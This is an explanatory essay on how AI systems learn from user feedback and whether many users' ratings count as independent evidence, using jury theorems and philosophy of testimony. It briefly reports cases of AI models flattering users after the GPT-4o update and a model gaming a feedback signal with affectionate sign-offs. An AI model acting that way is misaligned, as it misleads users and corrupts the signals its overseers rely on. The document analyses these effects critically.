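# Learning norms from many users when the users are not independent

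## How systems learn from many users, and what independence means

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's ratings of its outputs or their choices between outputs. Chatbots and coding assistants now learn this way from their own users as well as from hired raters. The developer adjusts the system towards what people approved of, so a view that many users express usually moves it further than one that few express.

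Whether a view deserves extra weight because many people hold it depends partly on how they came to agree. If a thousand people each looked into a question, they have supplied a good deal of evidence about it, but if they all repeated one newspaper article, they may have added little to the evidence in the article. People who repeat the same source lack what mathematicians and philosophers call independence, which has been studied since the eighteenth century, mostly in relation to juries and elections.

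### From a reaction to a trained model

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI described its three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, people write example answers, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them. Second, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The reward model also scores answers that no rater saw, so a quirk in the ratings can affect answers to prompts well beyond those where it arose.

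InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, but ordinary users can also give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT collected it in 2023. Users could give a thumbs up or down and add a comment, and if they asked for a second answer, they could rate it as better, worse or the same. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them. Optimising heavily for hearts also led the model to end with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which drew hearts without helping anyone.

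Some systems learn from ordinary use, without users pressing a feedback button. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model directly on users' follow-up messages, with no reward model or preference labels. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and that model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that can release a new version of Composer, the company's coding agent, every five hours. Most preference training is slower and uses data fixed at the time of collection, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls a static snapshot. In the fast cycle, people who use the model in the afternoon react to a version already changed by that morning's users.

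### The formula that pools everyone

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a to some prompt. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Given n comparisons, training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means maximising

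log σ(r(winner₁) − r(loser₁)) + … + log σ(r(winnerₙ) − r(loserₙ)).

The subscripts number the comparisons, and nothing in the expression identifies who made them. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the comparisons are independent given the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the formula also applies one preference mechanism to all raters. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states both assumptions together, that annotators are identical and that every comparison is an independent sample from the same distribution.

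Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 prefer A. The fitted gap between the scores is log(60/40), about 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.20. If nine other people then copy each rater, the data contain 1,000 comparisons, 600 of them for A. The gap is still 0.41, but the standard error falls to about 0.06. This overstates confidence, because the copies add no new information about the answers. If people copy only A's supporters, the tally becomes 600 to 40, and the copying also distorts the gap itself, raising it to about 2.7.

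OpenAI ran into a small version of the independence problem when it trained InstructGPT. Its contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. This addresses the correlation within one person's ranking, but not the correlation between contractors who make the same mistake.

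To account for differences between raters, statisticians often multiply the score gap in the formula by a reliability parameter β for each rater, so that careless raters count for less. The formula still has no term for dependence between raters, so it would count a hundred users who all copy one careful source as a hundred separate careful users.

Pooling loses information even when the raters are independent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. They show that raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The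 chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite a proof that collecting one comparison per user can fail to identify the answer with the highest average benefit, however many users there are.

### What a count of users might show

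Suppose a chatbot tells visitors to a city that they need not tip in restaurants, and 5,000 users mark the answer down. That many downvotes might be evidence for any of three kinds of claim, and a thumbs-down does not distinguish between them. The first is factual, such as that waiters there earn most of their income from tips. The second is about which standard is correct, such as that diners ought to tip. The third is that people in the city do tip and expect others to, which would make tipping a norm the group holds, whether or not it is a good one.

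Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes similar distinctions between the roles of hired raters and shows that the choice of role has practical consequences. If raters supply evidence about a fact, the developer should pick people in a position to know, and agreement among them is a good sign. If they supply evidence about a community's standards, the developer needs a representative pool and should not expect agreement, because a divided community ought to produce divided ratings. In a third role, raters have the authority to decide, so their vote may settle what the system does without being evidence of anything.

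Whether a standard can be correct is contested. We can ask how likely a majority is to be right only if a right answer exists before the vote and does not depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that the moral standards a society has already constructed supply such an answer, even if there are no moral truths beyond them. Someone who denies that there is any prior fact about whether diners ought to tip can still ask how many people think they should, but not how likely the majority is to be correct.

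Much user feedback concerns only the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected corrections and complaints from real conversations and had a language model judge which ones should apply to everybody who asks the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should. A typical example of the rest came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's verdicts, so the figure is rough.

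### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, in 1785. A group faces a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member votes, and the majority decides. Condorcet's theorem has two premises:

- Competence: every member has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
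- Independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on the probability that any other member is.

The probability of a correct majority therefore rises with group size (taking odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If n voters are independent and each is right with probability p, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. When p = 0.6, this probability is 0.60 for a single voter, about 0.75 for 11 voters, and about 0.98 for 101. It rises because the share of correct votes settles near 60% as the group grows, and 60% is a majority.

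A larger group amplifies whatever tendency its voters have, including a tendency to be wrong. If p is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

Later work usually defines reports as independent if, once we know the correct answer, learning one person's report does not change the probability of another's. Two competent people will still tend to agree because both get the answer right, and that kind of agreement is what makes them useful. The definition excludes any other link between their reports.

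### How strangers can be dependent

People who never communicate are causally independent, in that no one's report affects anyone else's. They may still be probabilistically dependent, because something else affects them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat as common influences. When people share evidence, one person's correct judgment makes it more likely that the evidence was sound, and so that the others judged correctly too.

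Suppose everyone relies on one source, which is sound on three questions out of four, whichever answer is correct. Readers are right with probability 0.7 when the source is sound and 0.3 when it misleads, and they make up their minds separately. Each reader is then right with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, exactly as in Condorcet's example. Learning that one reader was right raises the probability for the next only from 0.60 to 0.65, which would be easy to miss in data. Its effect on a large majority is hard to miss:

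| Voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, one shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The values in the right-hand column never exceed 0.75, because a large majority is right exactly when the source is sound. Jury theorems for correlated votes show how reliable a majority remains under various kinds of dependence.

Users of AI systems mostly do not meet but have a great deal in common. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's feedback features discourage discussion among users, which keeps one user's rating from influencing another's. But every user sees the same features, so any slant in the wording or layout reaches all of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which phrasing and order changed people's answers. For example, people choose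 differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". Raters who answer at random mostly add noise, which averages out over many ratings, but the error from a question that pushes everyone the same way remains however many people answer.

Hired raters have even more in common. The InstructGPT contractors worked from the same detailed instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but we can't determine from that percentage alone how much of the agreement came from recognizing the better answer and how much came from following the same instructions.

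A common cause can also be a trait that most people have. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that included, among other changes, a new reward signal built from users' thumbs up and down. The model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and the company started to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes had combined to produce the shift, and that user feedback had probably amplified it because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Users could all reward agreement without consulting one another. A small live test before the release had looked good, which is unsurprising because the people in it would have shared the same taste for agreement.

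### Five kinds of dependence

Common causes are one of five ways in which users' reports can fail to be independent. The tipping example can illustrate each.

- Copying: a user sees a friend's post complaining about the chatbot's answer and marks it down without checking. A standard model has an opinion leader whose view each voter copies with some probability.
- A common cause: hundreds of users have read the same out-of-date article about waiters' pay, and each objects separately.
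- Coordination: a restaurant owners' association asks its members to mark the answer down, and they do, whatever they privately think of it.
- Strategic reporting: a user thinks the answer deserves 3 out of 10, expects two others to give it 6, and enters 0. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, work through these numbers. The average comes out at 4 where honesty would have made it 5, so the exaggeration pays. Had the system taken the median, the result would have been 6 either way.
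- Fake accounts: one restaurant owner opens 200 accounts and marks the answer down from each.

Copying and common causes are easy to confuse because both can lead many sincere people to say the same thing. They differ in whether one report caused another. A user who copied a friend's complaint would not have complained without the friend's post, but people who complained after reading the same article would have done so even if one of them had stayed silent. Coordination requires an agreement, whereas a strategic user can act alone on a guess about what others will say. Fake accounts make the number of people reporting look larger than it is.

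How much harm each kind of dependence does depends on what the count is meant to show. Copied reports add little evidence about how much waiters earn. But if the question is whether people in the city hold a norm of tipping, someone who picked it up by imitation still counts, because they hold it as much as anyone else. Most people acquire most norms this way. Fake accounts spoil both inferences because they add no evidence about earnings and no real people who might hold the norm.

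### Independent judgment and random sampling

Independence is also easy to confuse with random sampling. Sampling determines which people the system hears from, while independence is about how their judgments relate to one another. A random sample of a town where everyone reads the same newspaper represents the town well, but the judgments of the people in it are still dependent. Forty engineers on four continents who have never met might judge quite independently, but they represent only engineers.

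User feedback is rarely a random sample. In the data that Han and colleagues used, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and the hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the goodbye. Few came from people who wanted a quick fact and left. The choice of raters can also matter a good deal. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of raters who had labelled the same items and found large disagreements on individual items, but both pools ranked the competing models in the same order. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers borrow from the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies.

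Random sampling is largely enough to find out what a group believes or expects. If a researcher draws 1,000 users at random and they answer honestly, the share who say that people ought to tip will fall within about three percentage points of the share among all users, 19 times out of 20. This holds even if the users learned the view from each other, because the draws are independent even though the opinions are not. Under those conditions, the Bradley–Terry picture of separate draws from one population is a reasonable description of the data. But the sample measures users' opinions, which may be mistaken. If an out-of-date article has misled 70% of users about waiters' pay, about 70% of a random sample will hold that false belief too.

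## The case that large crowds stay reliable when votes are correlated

Users who read the same articles and copy one another do not meet Condorcet's independence condition, but mathematicians, economists and philosophers have shown that much of his theorem holds without it. If votes are weakly correlated on average, or strongly correlated only within small groups, the majority of a large group of competent people is still almost certain to be right. This is the best argument for a system that gives weight to what many users report without checking that they reached their views independently.

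Like Condorcet's theorem, the argument applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as how much waiters earn from tips.

### How much correlation a majority can absorb

Suppose n people vote and each is right with probability p. On average a share p of the votes will be right, and the majority goes wrong when the actual share falls below one half. The variance of that share, which measures how far it tends to stray from p, is

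p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) · c,

where c is the average covariance between two people's votes. Covariance is a measure of how far two votes tend to be right or wrong together, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the correlation ρ. The first term shrinks as the crowd grows, because separate mistakes cancel out. The second term approaches c and stays there, however many people join.

In 1992 Krishna Ladha turned this into a guarantee, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate. Write m for the margin p − ½ and V for the variance above. The probability of a correct majority is then at least

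m² / (m² + V).

People may differ in competence, in which case p is the average, and their votes may depend on each other in any way. With p = 0.6, an unlimited crowd is right at least 98% of the time if the average correlation is 0.001, and at least 81% of the time if it is 0.01.

These figures are lower bounds, and the actual values are often much higher. For 101 independent voters with p = 0.6, the formula guarantees only 81%, but the true figure is 98%. The guarantee is low because it must hold for the worst arrangement of votes with the same variance.

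Negative correlation between votes makes the majority more reliable. Arrhenius and Markström imagine a group in which a bare majority, chosen at random each time, is always right. In a group of 101, the majority would never be wrong even though each person would be right barely more than half the time. Real crowds don't balance this neatly, but people who rely on rival sources may make different mistakes, which lowers the average correlation.

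Some measured correlations are substantial. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines pairs of open-weight AI models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, a committee of unlimited size with the correlations typical of those pairs would be wrong 4% to 18% of the time, compared with 20% for one model alone.

### Small clusters and wide networks

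Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves the most general result in favour of crowds. If each person's vote leans towards the truth, whichever answer is true, and the average covariance between people approaches zero as the population grows, then the probability that the crowd finds the right answer approaches 1. The theorem covers majority votes, votes among several options, medians and averages. Under these conditions, both terms of the variance vanish, so the average vote converges to its expected value, which favours the truth.

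Small clusters meet this condition easily. Suppose 10,010 users live in 1,001 households of ten, and each household votes as one, independently of the others. The correlation within a household is 1, but almost every pair of users comes from two different households, so the average correlation across all pairs is only about 0.0009. The households amount to 1,001 independent voters, and with p = 0.6 their majority is practically certain to be right.

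However, the number of clusters has to grow with the population. If every user repeats one of five news outlets with equal audiences, and each outlet is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time whether there are a thousand users or a billion.

Pivato also considers social networks. In the simplest version, only people with a direct tie are correlated, and the crowd converges on the truth as long as the average number of ties grows more slowly than the population. This allows a few people to have very large followings. But this version leaves out the correlation between people who copy the same blogger without ever having met. A more general version lets correlation extend through chains of acquaintance, provided it fades fast enough. If each step along the chain reaches up to three times as many people as the last, the correlation has to fall by more than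 a factor of three per step. If everyone follows one blogger, all users are within two steps of one another, so the correlation has no distance over which to fade.

Large crowds can also stay reliable after discussion. Pivato uses a standard model in which people replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and other people's. If the crowd would have converged on the truth before the discussion, it still does afterwards, as long as each person's total influence stays below a fixed cap, however large the population. The model leaves out anything people might learn from talking, so it shows only that talking is compatible with a reliable crowd.

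Pivato doubts that modern democracies meet these conditions. The network models assume that people's ties form independently of their opinions, but in practice people seek out those who agree with them. And when a few companies own most of the media, most voters get their information from very few independent sources. Both worries also apply to a chatbot's users, who may rely on the same few websites and, increasingly, on the chatbot itself.

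### One leader and many followers

The argument that large crowds stay reliable is hardest to make when everyone can copy the same source. Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong modelled this source in 1989 as an opinion leader who is as competent as everyone else. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works out how much correlation such a leader produces.

1. The leader is right with probability p. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise decides alone, again with probability p of being right. Overall, then, each voter is right with probability πp + (1 − π)p = p.
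2. If the leader is right, a voter is right with probability p + π(1 − p). If the leader is wrong, only people who decided alone can be right, so the probability is (1 − π)p.
3. Given the leader's answer, the voters are independent of one another. Two of them are therefore both right with probability p · [p + π(1 − p)]² + (1 − p) · [(1 − π)p]², which simplifies to p² + π²p(1 − p).
4. Two independent voters would both be right with probability p². The difference, π²p(1 − p), is the covariance. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives ρ = π².

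The square appears because the leader links two voters only if both copy, which happens with probability π². A leader whom 30% of people copy therefore produces a correlation of only 0.09.

In a very large crowd, the share of correct votes settles at one of the two values in step 2. When the leader is right, that share is above p and the majority is right. When the leader is wrong, the majority is still right if (1 − π)p is more than one half, which means

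π < 1 − 1/(2p).

Below this threshold, a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right, because the independent thinkers outvote the followers, but above it the crowd is right only when the leader is right.

For p = 0.6, the threshold for π is 1/6, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03. At π = 0.1, a large crowd is reliable. At π = 0.3, only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the votes are correct when the leader is wrong, so even an unlimited crowd is right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time, the same as any single member.

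| Voters | Nobody copies | π = 0.1 (ρ = 0.01) | π = 0.3 (ρ = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 1,001 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.60 |

In the last column, eleven people do better than a thousand. When the leader is wrong, a small group can by chance contain enough independent thinkers with the right answer to outvote the followers, but in a large group the followers reliably make the majority wrong.

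In the household example, members of the same household agreed perfectly, yet the majority was almost never wrong. Here no two voters have a correlation above 0.09, but adding voters beyond the first few makes the majority less reliable. The link between any two users can be even weaker than with the shared source in the previous section. At the threshold correlation, learning that one user was right raises the probability that the next is right from 60% to only about 61%.

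Ladha's guarantee for an unlimited crowd drops to p at the same correlation, (1 − 1/(2p))². So if p = 0.6 and the average correlation is below about 0.028, a large enough crowd is more accurate than its average member, whatever the pattern of dependence. At that correlation, no pattern of dependence makes an unlimited crowd less accurate than a single leader does.

Leaders may know more or less than their followers, and Karge shows that the covariance then depends only on π and the leader's competence. The threshold for π stays the same, because it depends on how the crowd votes when the leader is wrong, not on how often the leader is wrong. Above the threshold, the crowd is as accurate as its leader. With π = 0.3 and followers who would be right 60% of the time on their own, a leader who is right 90% of the time produces a crowd that is right 90% of the time. If the leader is right only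 half the time, so is the crowd. Copying can therefore improve a crowd's accuracy, but the improvement comes from the leader's competence, and adding followers doesn't increase it.

Karge also gives a version for more than two options. Let Δ be how much more likely people are, on average, to approve the right option than any wrong one when they decide for themselves. A large crowd is reliable if π is below Δ/(1 + Δ). In the two-option case with p = 0.6, Δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which gives 1/6 again. For 100 people with Δ = 0.3, five options, π = 0.1 and a leader who is right half the time, the result guarantees only a 48% chance of a correct outcome. With 1,000 people the guarantee rises to over 99.9%, so adding people still helps when π is below the threshold.

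### A bloc that votes wrongly together

The same algebra shows how large a coordinated group must be to overturn an honest majority. Suppose a bloc casts a share s of the votes, all of them wrong, while everyone else votes independently and is right with probability p. In a large crowd, the share of correct votes is (1 − s)p. This is more than one half only if s is below 1 − 1/(2p), the same limit that applies to π in the opinion leader case.

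| Competence p | Share of followers or bloc members that tips a large crowd | Correlation ρ if they follow a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 29% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.20 |

With p = 0.55, 550 of 1,000 honest users are right and 450 are wrong. Adding a bloc of 100 users who vote for the wrong answer, about 9% of the new total, would tie the vote. In the tipping example, the restaurant owners' association could do this without persuading anyone if it could get 100 members to vote together.

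A hostile bloc does more damage than an honest leader with a following of the same size, because the followers vote correctly whenever the leader does, while the bloc can be wrong every time. Adding honest users helps only if the bloc doesn't grow along with them. The thresholds apply to majority votes, not to the number of people it takes to shift a trained model.

A bloc can sway a crowd most easily on questions that people find hard. If users are right 90% of the time, nearly half of the votes could come from a bloc without changing the outcome, but if they are right only slightly more than half the time, a small bloc can decide it. Hard questions are also where a developer would most want a crowd's help.

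### Why the average correlation is not enough

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows that a developer can't tell how far to trust the majority just by measuring the correlation between users. Take three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. If they were independent, their majority would be right 84% of the time. With the correlation, it could be right as little as 70% of the time, which is worse than a single juror, or as much as 90%, which is better than independent jurors. The result depends on how often all three err together. Kaniovski also describes a family of cases in which correlation doesn't change the majority's accuracy.

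Correlation can also upset the rule that more people are better. In one of Kaniovski's models, every pair of jurors has the same correlation ρ and there is no further dependence among three or more. For an odd number of jurors n, correlation then lowers the probability of a correct majority by

ρ · n(n − 1) · (p − ½) · C(n − 2, (n − 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2).

When each juror is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75) and the correlation between votes is ρ = 0.4, a majority vote of three jurors is right 73% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Adding jurors can also lower accuracy before raising it. With ρ = 0.21, accuracy falls from 78.6% with five jurors to 78.4% with seven, then rises to 78.8% with nine.

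The eventual recovery in this model is only weak reassurance about large crowds, because the model does not allow a large jury to be strongly correlated. If ρ went above roughly 2/(n − 1), or about 0.02 for 101 jurors, the probabilities would become negative. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether a large crowd with a correlation of 0.09 would recover, and in the opinion-leader model it does not.

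Another process with almost the same correlation makes a large crowd more reliable. In 1993 Sven Berg modelled the spread of opinions as draws from an urn. Suppose an urn holds six white balls, which stand for correct votes, and four black ones, which stand for wrong votes. Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same colour, so every vote makes the next one more likely to agree. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 overall, and the correlation between any two votes is 1/11, or about 0.09. An unlimited crowd is then right about 75% of the time, compared with 60% under an opinion leader.

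The shared article in the previous section produced a correlation of 0.125, higher than either, yet its readers also reached 75%. We can't judge a crowd's reliability from the correlation alone, so we also need to know what produces it.

### The tension between independence and competence

Condorcet's theorem leads to some odd conclusions. If each of 100,000 independent voters is right with probability 0.51, the majority is wrong in only about one in eight billion elections. Philosophers looking for the faulty premise usually suspect independence. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that the problem is combining independence with the premise that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, because we can defend either premise only by giving up the other.

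Judges who vote on whether a defendant is guilty are plausibly right more often than not across the many cases they hear. But their votes are correlated across those cases, because all the judges in a case see the same witnesses and fingerprints.

We can remove the correlation by considering one case at a time and holding the evidence and every other common influence fixed. The remaining differences are private, such as who slept badly or missed a remark, and these are plausibly independent. But the judges must then be competent on that particular case, and if an innocent defendant has falsely confessed, most of them will probably get it wrong. The defence of competence relied on an average over cases, so it doesn't establish competence on the single case for which independence was defended.

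An observer also cannot easily check whether users are competent on a given question. Suppose 95% of users reject a chatbot's claim about waiters' pay. This suggests that users' competence on the question is close to either 1 or 0. To find out which, the developer would have to know what waiters earn, and then would not need to consult the users. Dietrich concludes that establishing competence on a given question may be even harder than answering it.

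### Larger crowds do better, up to a limit

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, preserve part of Condorcet's conclusion. They assume that votes are independent given the problem, where the "problem" includes the shared evidence and all other common causes. They also weaken the competence assumption. People may be bad at some problems, as long as their competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. For example, they must be 70% likely to be right at least as often as they are 30% likely to be right.

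They prove from these premises that a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one, and usually more so. But as the group grows, its accuracy approaches a limit, which is the probability that the problem is easy (people are more likely to be right than wrong) plus half the probability that people are equally likely to be right or wrong. In their example, a government asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming. If 80% of such questions are easy and the rest are hard, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% as the panel grows. On the hard questions, the whole profession is looking at misleading data, so adding more economists would not correct the majority's mistake.

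The condition about amounts above and below one half is essential. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that half of all problems are easy, with each person 99% likely to be right, and half are slightly misleading, with each person 49% likely to be right. One person is then right 74% of the time, a panel of 101 about 71%, and a panel of 10,001 only about 51%. Although average competence is high, the largest panel does worst because its majority is almost always wrong on the misleading problems and can improve only slightly on the easy ones, where individuals are already nearly perfect.

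This also explains why the opinion-leader and shared-article tables differ so much. It was more common for readers of the article to have a 70% chance of being right than a 30% chance, so the condition holds and accuracy rises steadily. With π = 0.3, voters have a 42% chance of being right when the opinion leader is wrong, and no cases with a 58% chance offset this, so the condition fails and larger crowds do worse.

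The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one possible way for a crowd to escape the limit altogether, in which each new person brings independent evidence. For instance, doctors might each run a separate test on the same patient. Even then, the tests must have no common influence apart from the patient's true condition, which the entry treats as implausible. Some feedback on coding assistants comes fairly close, since programmers who run a suggestion in their own projects each test it separately. By contrast, users who rate an answer about waiters' pay from memory mostly draw on the same articles and hearsay.

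Better evidence may improve a crowd's reliability more than extra users would. In the shared-article example, 101 readers had already reached the 75% limit. Adding readers could not raise that limit, but it would rise to 90% if the article were sound nine times out of ten. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend education and discussion before a vote on similar grounds. Discussion makes people's evidence more alike, but it can also make them more competent on the problem in front of them.

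For factual questions, a developer can estimate the limit by checking how often large majorities of users were right on similar questions in the past, though the estimate is less reliable when the questions are less similar. For the question of whether diners ought to tip, there is no agreed list of past answers to check against. A society's shared moral assumptions could mislead users as an out-of-date article could, and a near-unanimous crowd would look the same whether or not those assumptions were misleading.

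## The case for counting only independent voices

Suppose a developer reads one user's claim that waiters in a city earn most of their income from tips, and then a second user makes the same claim. The developer can't use jury theorems to work out how much the second report adds, because those theorems describe whole crowds whose pattern of dependence is already known. Philosophers who study testimony have mostly answered that a further opinion adds support only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions already counted. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, called this "completely uncontroversial".

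If only independent voices should count, ordinary preference learning gives popular views too much weight, because the Bradley–Terry formula counts every comparison in full. Like the jury theorems, this principle applies only to questions with a correct answer.

### Gurus, rumours and teachers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and asks whether the novice should side with the one who has more colleagues in agreement. One of the experts might be a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore right as often as he is, but even ten thousand of them give the novice no more reason to believe him than his own word does. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible after hearing it from four people than from one if all four only passed it on.

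Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), applies the point to an old argument that treats nearly universal belief in God as evidence that God exists. He replies that a handful of people who reached a belief independently might be better evidence for it than many millions who did not. For example, the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high, though more people would then live by Islamic norms.

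Kelly also discusses a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophy students of his generation at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe that each group had reached its view by independent reflection. Kelly does not conclude that students should stop trusting their teachers. A student with a good teacher may be right more often by deferring than by thinking alone, but the student's belief then adds no evidence beyond the teacher's.

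### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), describes someone cheating in a logic exam who can see the papers of three neighbours, all equally good at logic. Anna answered that a statement is false, while Beth and Chad answered that it is true. The two-to-one majority gives the cheat more reason to answer "true", unless the cheat saw Chad copy from Beth.

Leave Anna aside and suppose that Beth is right 5/6 of the time and that "true" and "false" were equally likely beforehand. Once we see Beth's answer, the odds that it is correct are 5 to 1. If Chad's answer matches, Bayes' rule tells us to multiply those odds by

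P(Chad agrees, if Beth is right) / P(Chad agrees, if Beth is wrong).

| How Chad answers | Agrees if Beth is right | Agrees if Beth is wrong | Odds multiplied by | Probability that their shared answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone and is right 5/6 of the time | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 25/26 ≈ 0.96 |
| Copies blindly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Copies, but catches half of Beth's errors and spoils no correct answer | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
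| Rolls a die, copies on one to five, and gives the opposite answer on a six | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

Goldman derived this multiplier in general form. He calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of the source if their multiplier is 1, meaning they are as likely to agree with the source when it is wrong as when it is right. Their agreement adds no evidence, even if they agree only 80% or 40% of the time.

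With these multipliers, a small group can also outweigh a large one. Two people who work separately and agree produce odds of 25 to 1. If Beth and a thousand students who copied her blindly give the opposite answer, they produce odds of only 5 to 1 the other way, so the pair's answer is still favoured by 5 to 1. Goldman's own example is creationists. He thinks they depend on their leaders much more than evolutionary scientists do, so they would not become more credible than the scientists by outnumbering them.

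### Copying a source after vetting it

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that the principle ignores what people do before they defer. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, adapts a case from Lackey in which two food analysts disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. A third analyst, who never saw the sample, listens to both and adopts the finding of the one she knows to be careful. Her belief depends entirely on her colleague's, but Lackey argues that it still adds support. On her view, the third analyst would not have accepted the finding if it had clashed with what she knows about food analysis, or if she had reason to doubt her colleague. She also takes responsibility for the claim by asserting it herself.

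David Coady raised a similar objection against Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006). Suppose several sensible people repeat whatever a particular weather forecaster predicts. As Alves and Posselt report the argument, these people may know nothing about the weather but still be good judges of forecasters, in which case their willingness to follow this one is evidence that the forecaster is good. More independence might even make things worse, since someone with no talent for forecasting can only spoil a good forecast by mixing in their own guesses.

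Lackey accepts that a blind copier adds nothing, but does not think we need a principle about dependence to explain why. The principle Lackey attacks is about epistemic peers, people with equal evidence and reasoning ability. Someone who would copy any answer, however absurd, does not reason well enough to be anyone's peer. Barnett replies that some philosophers define peers by accuracy, and that a blind copier is exactly as accurate as the source. Barnett also offers a case in which everybody reasons well.

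### Predicting agreement in advance

Barnett gives an example about chicken-sexing, the job of telling male chickens from female ones. Dawn judges by how a chicken moves its head, while millions of other people judge by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions of others say it is male.

An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because one method has failed on this chicken and nothing suggests which. If Dawn had given no answer, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million had used the strut method. Their verdicts count as one, even though they may never have met and none of them is irrational, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

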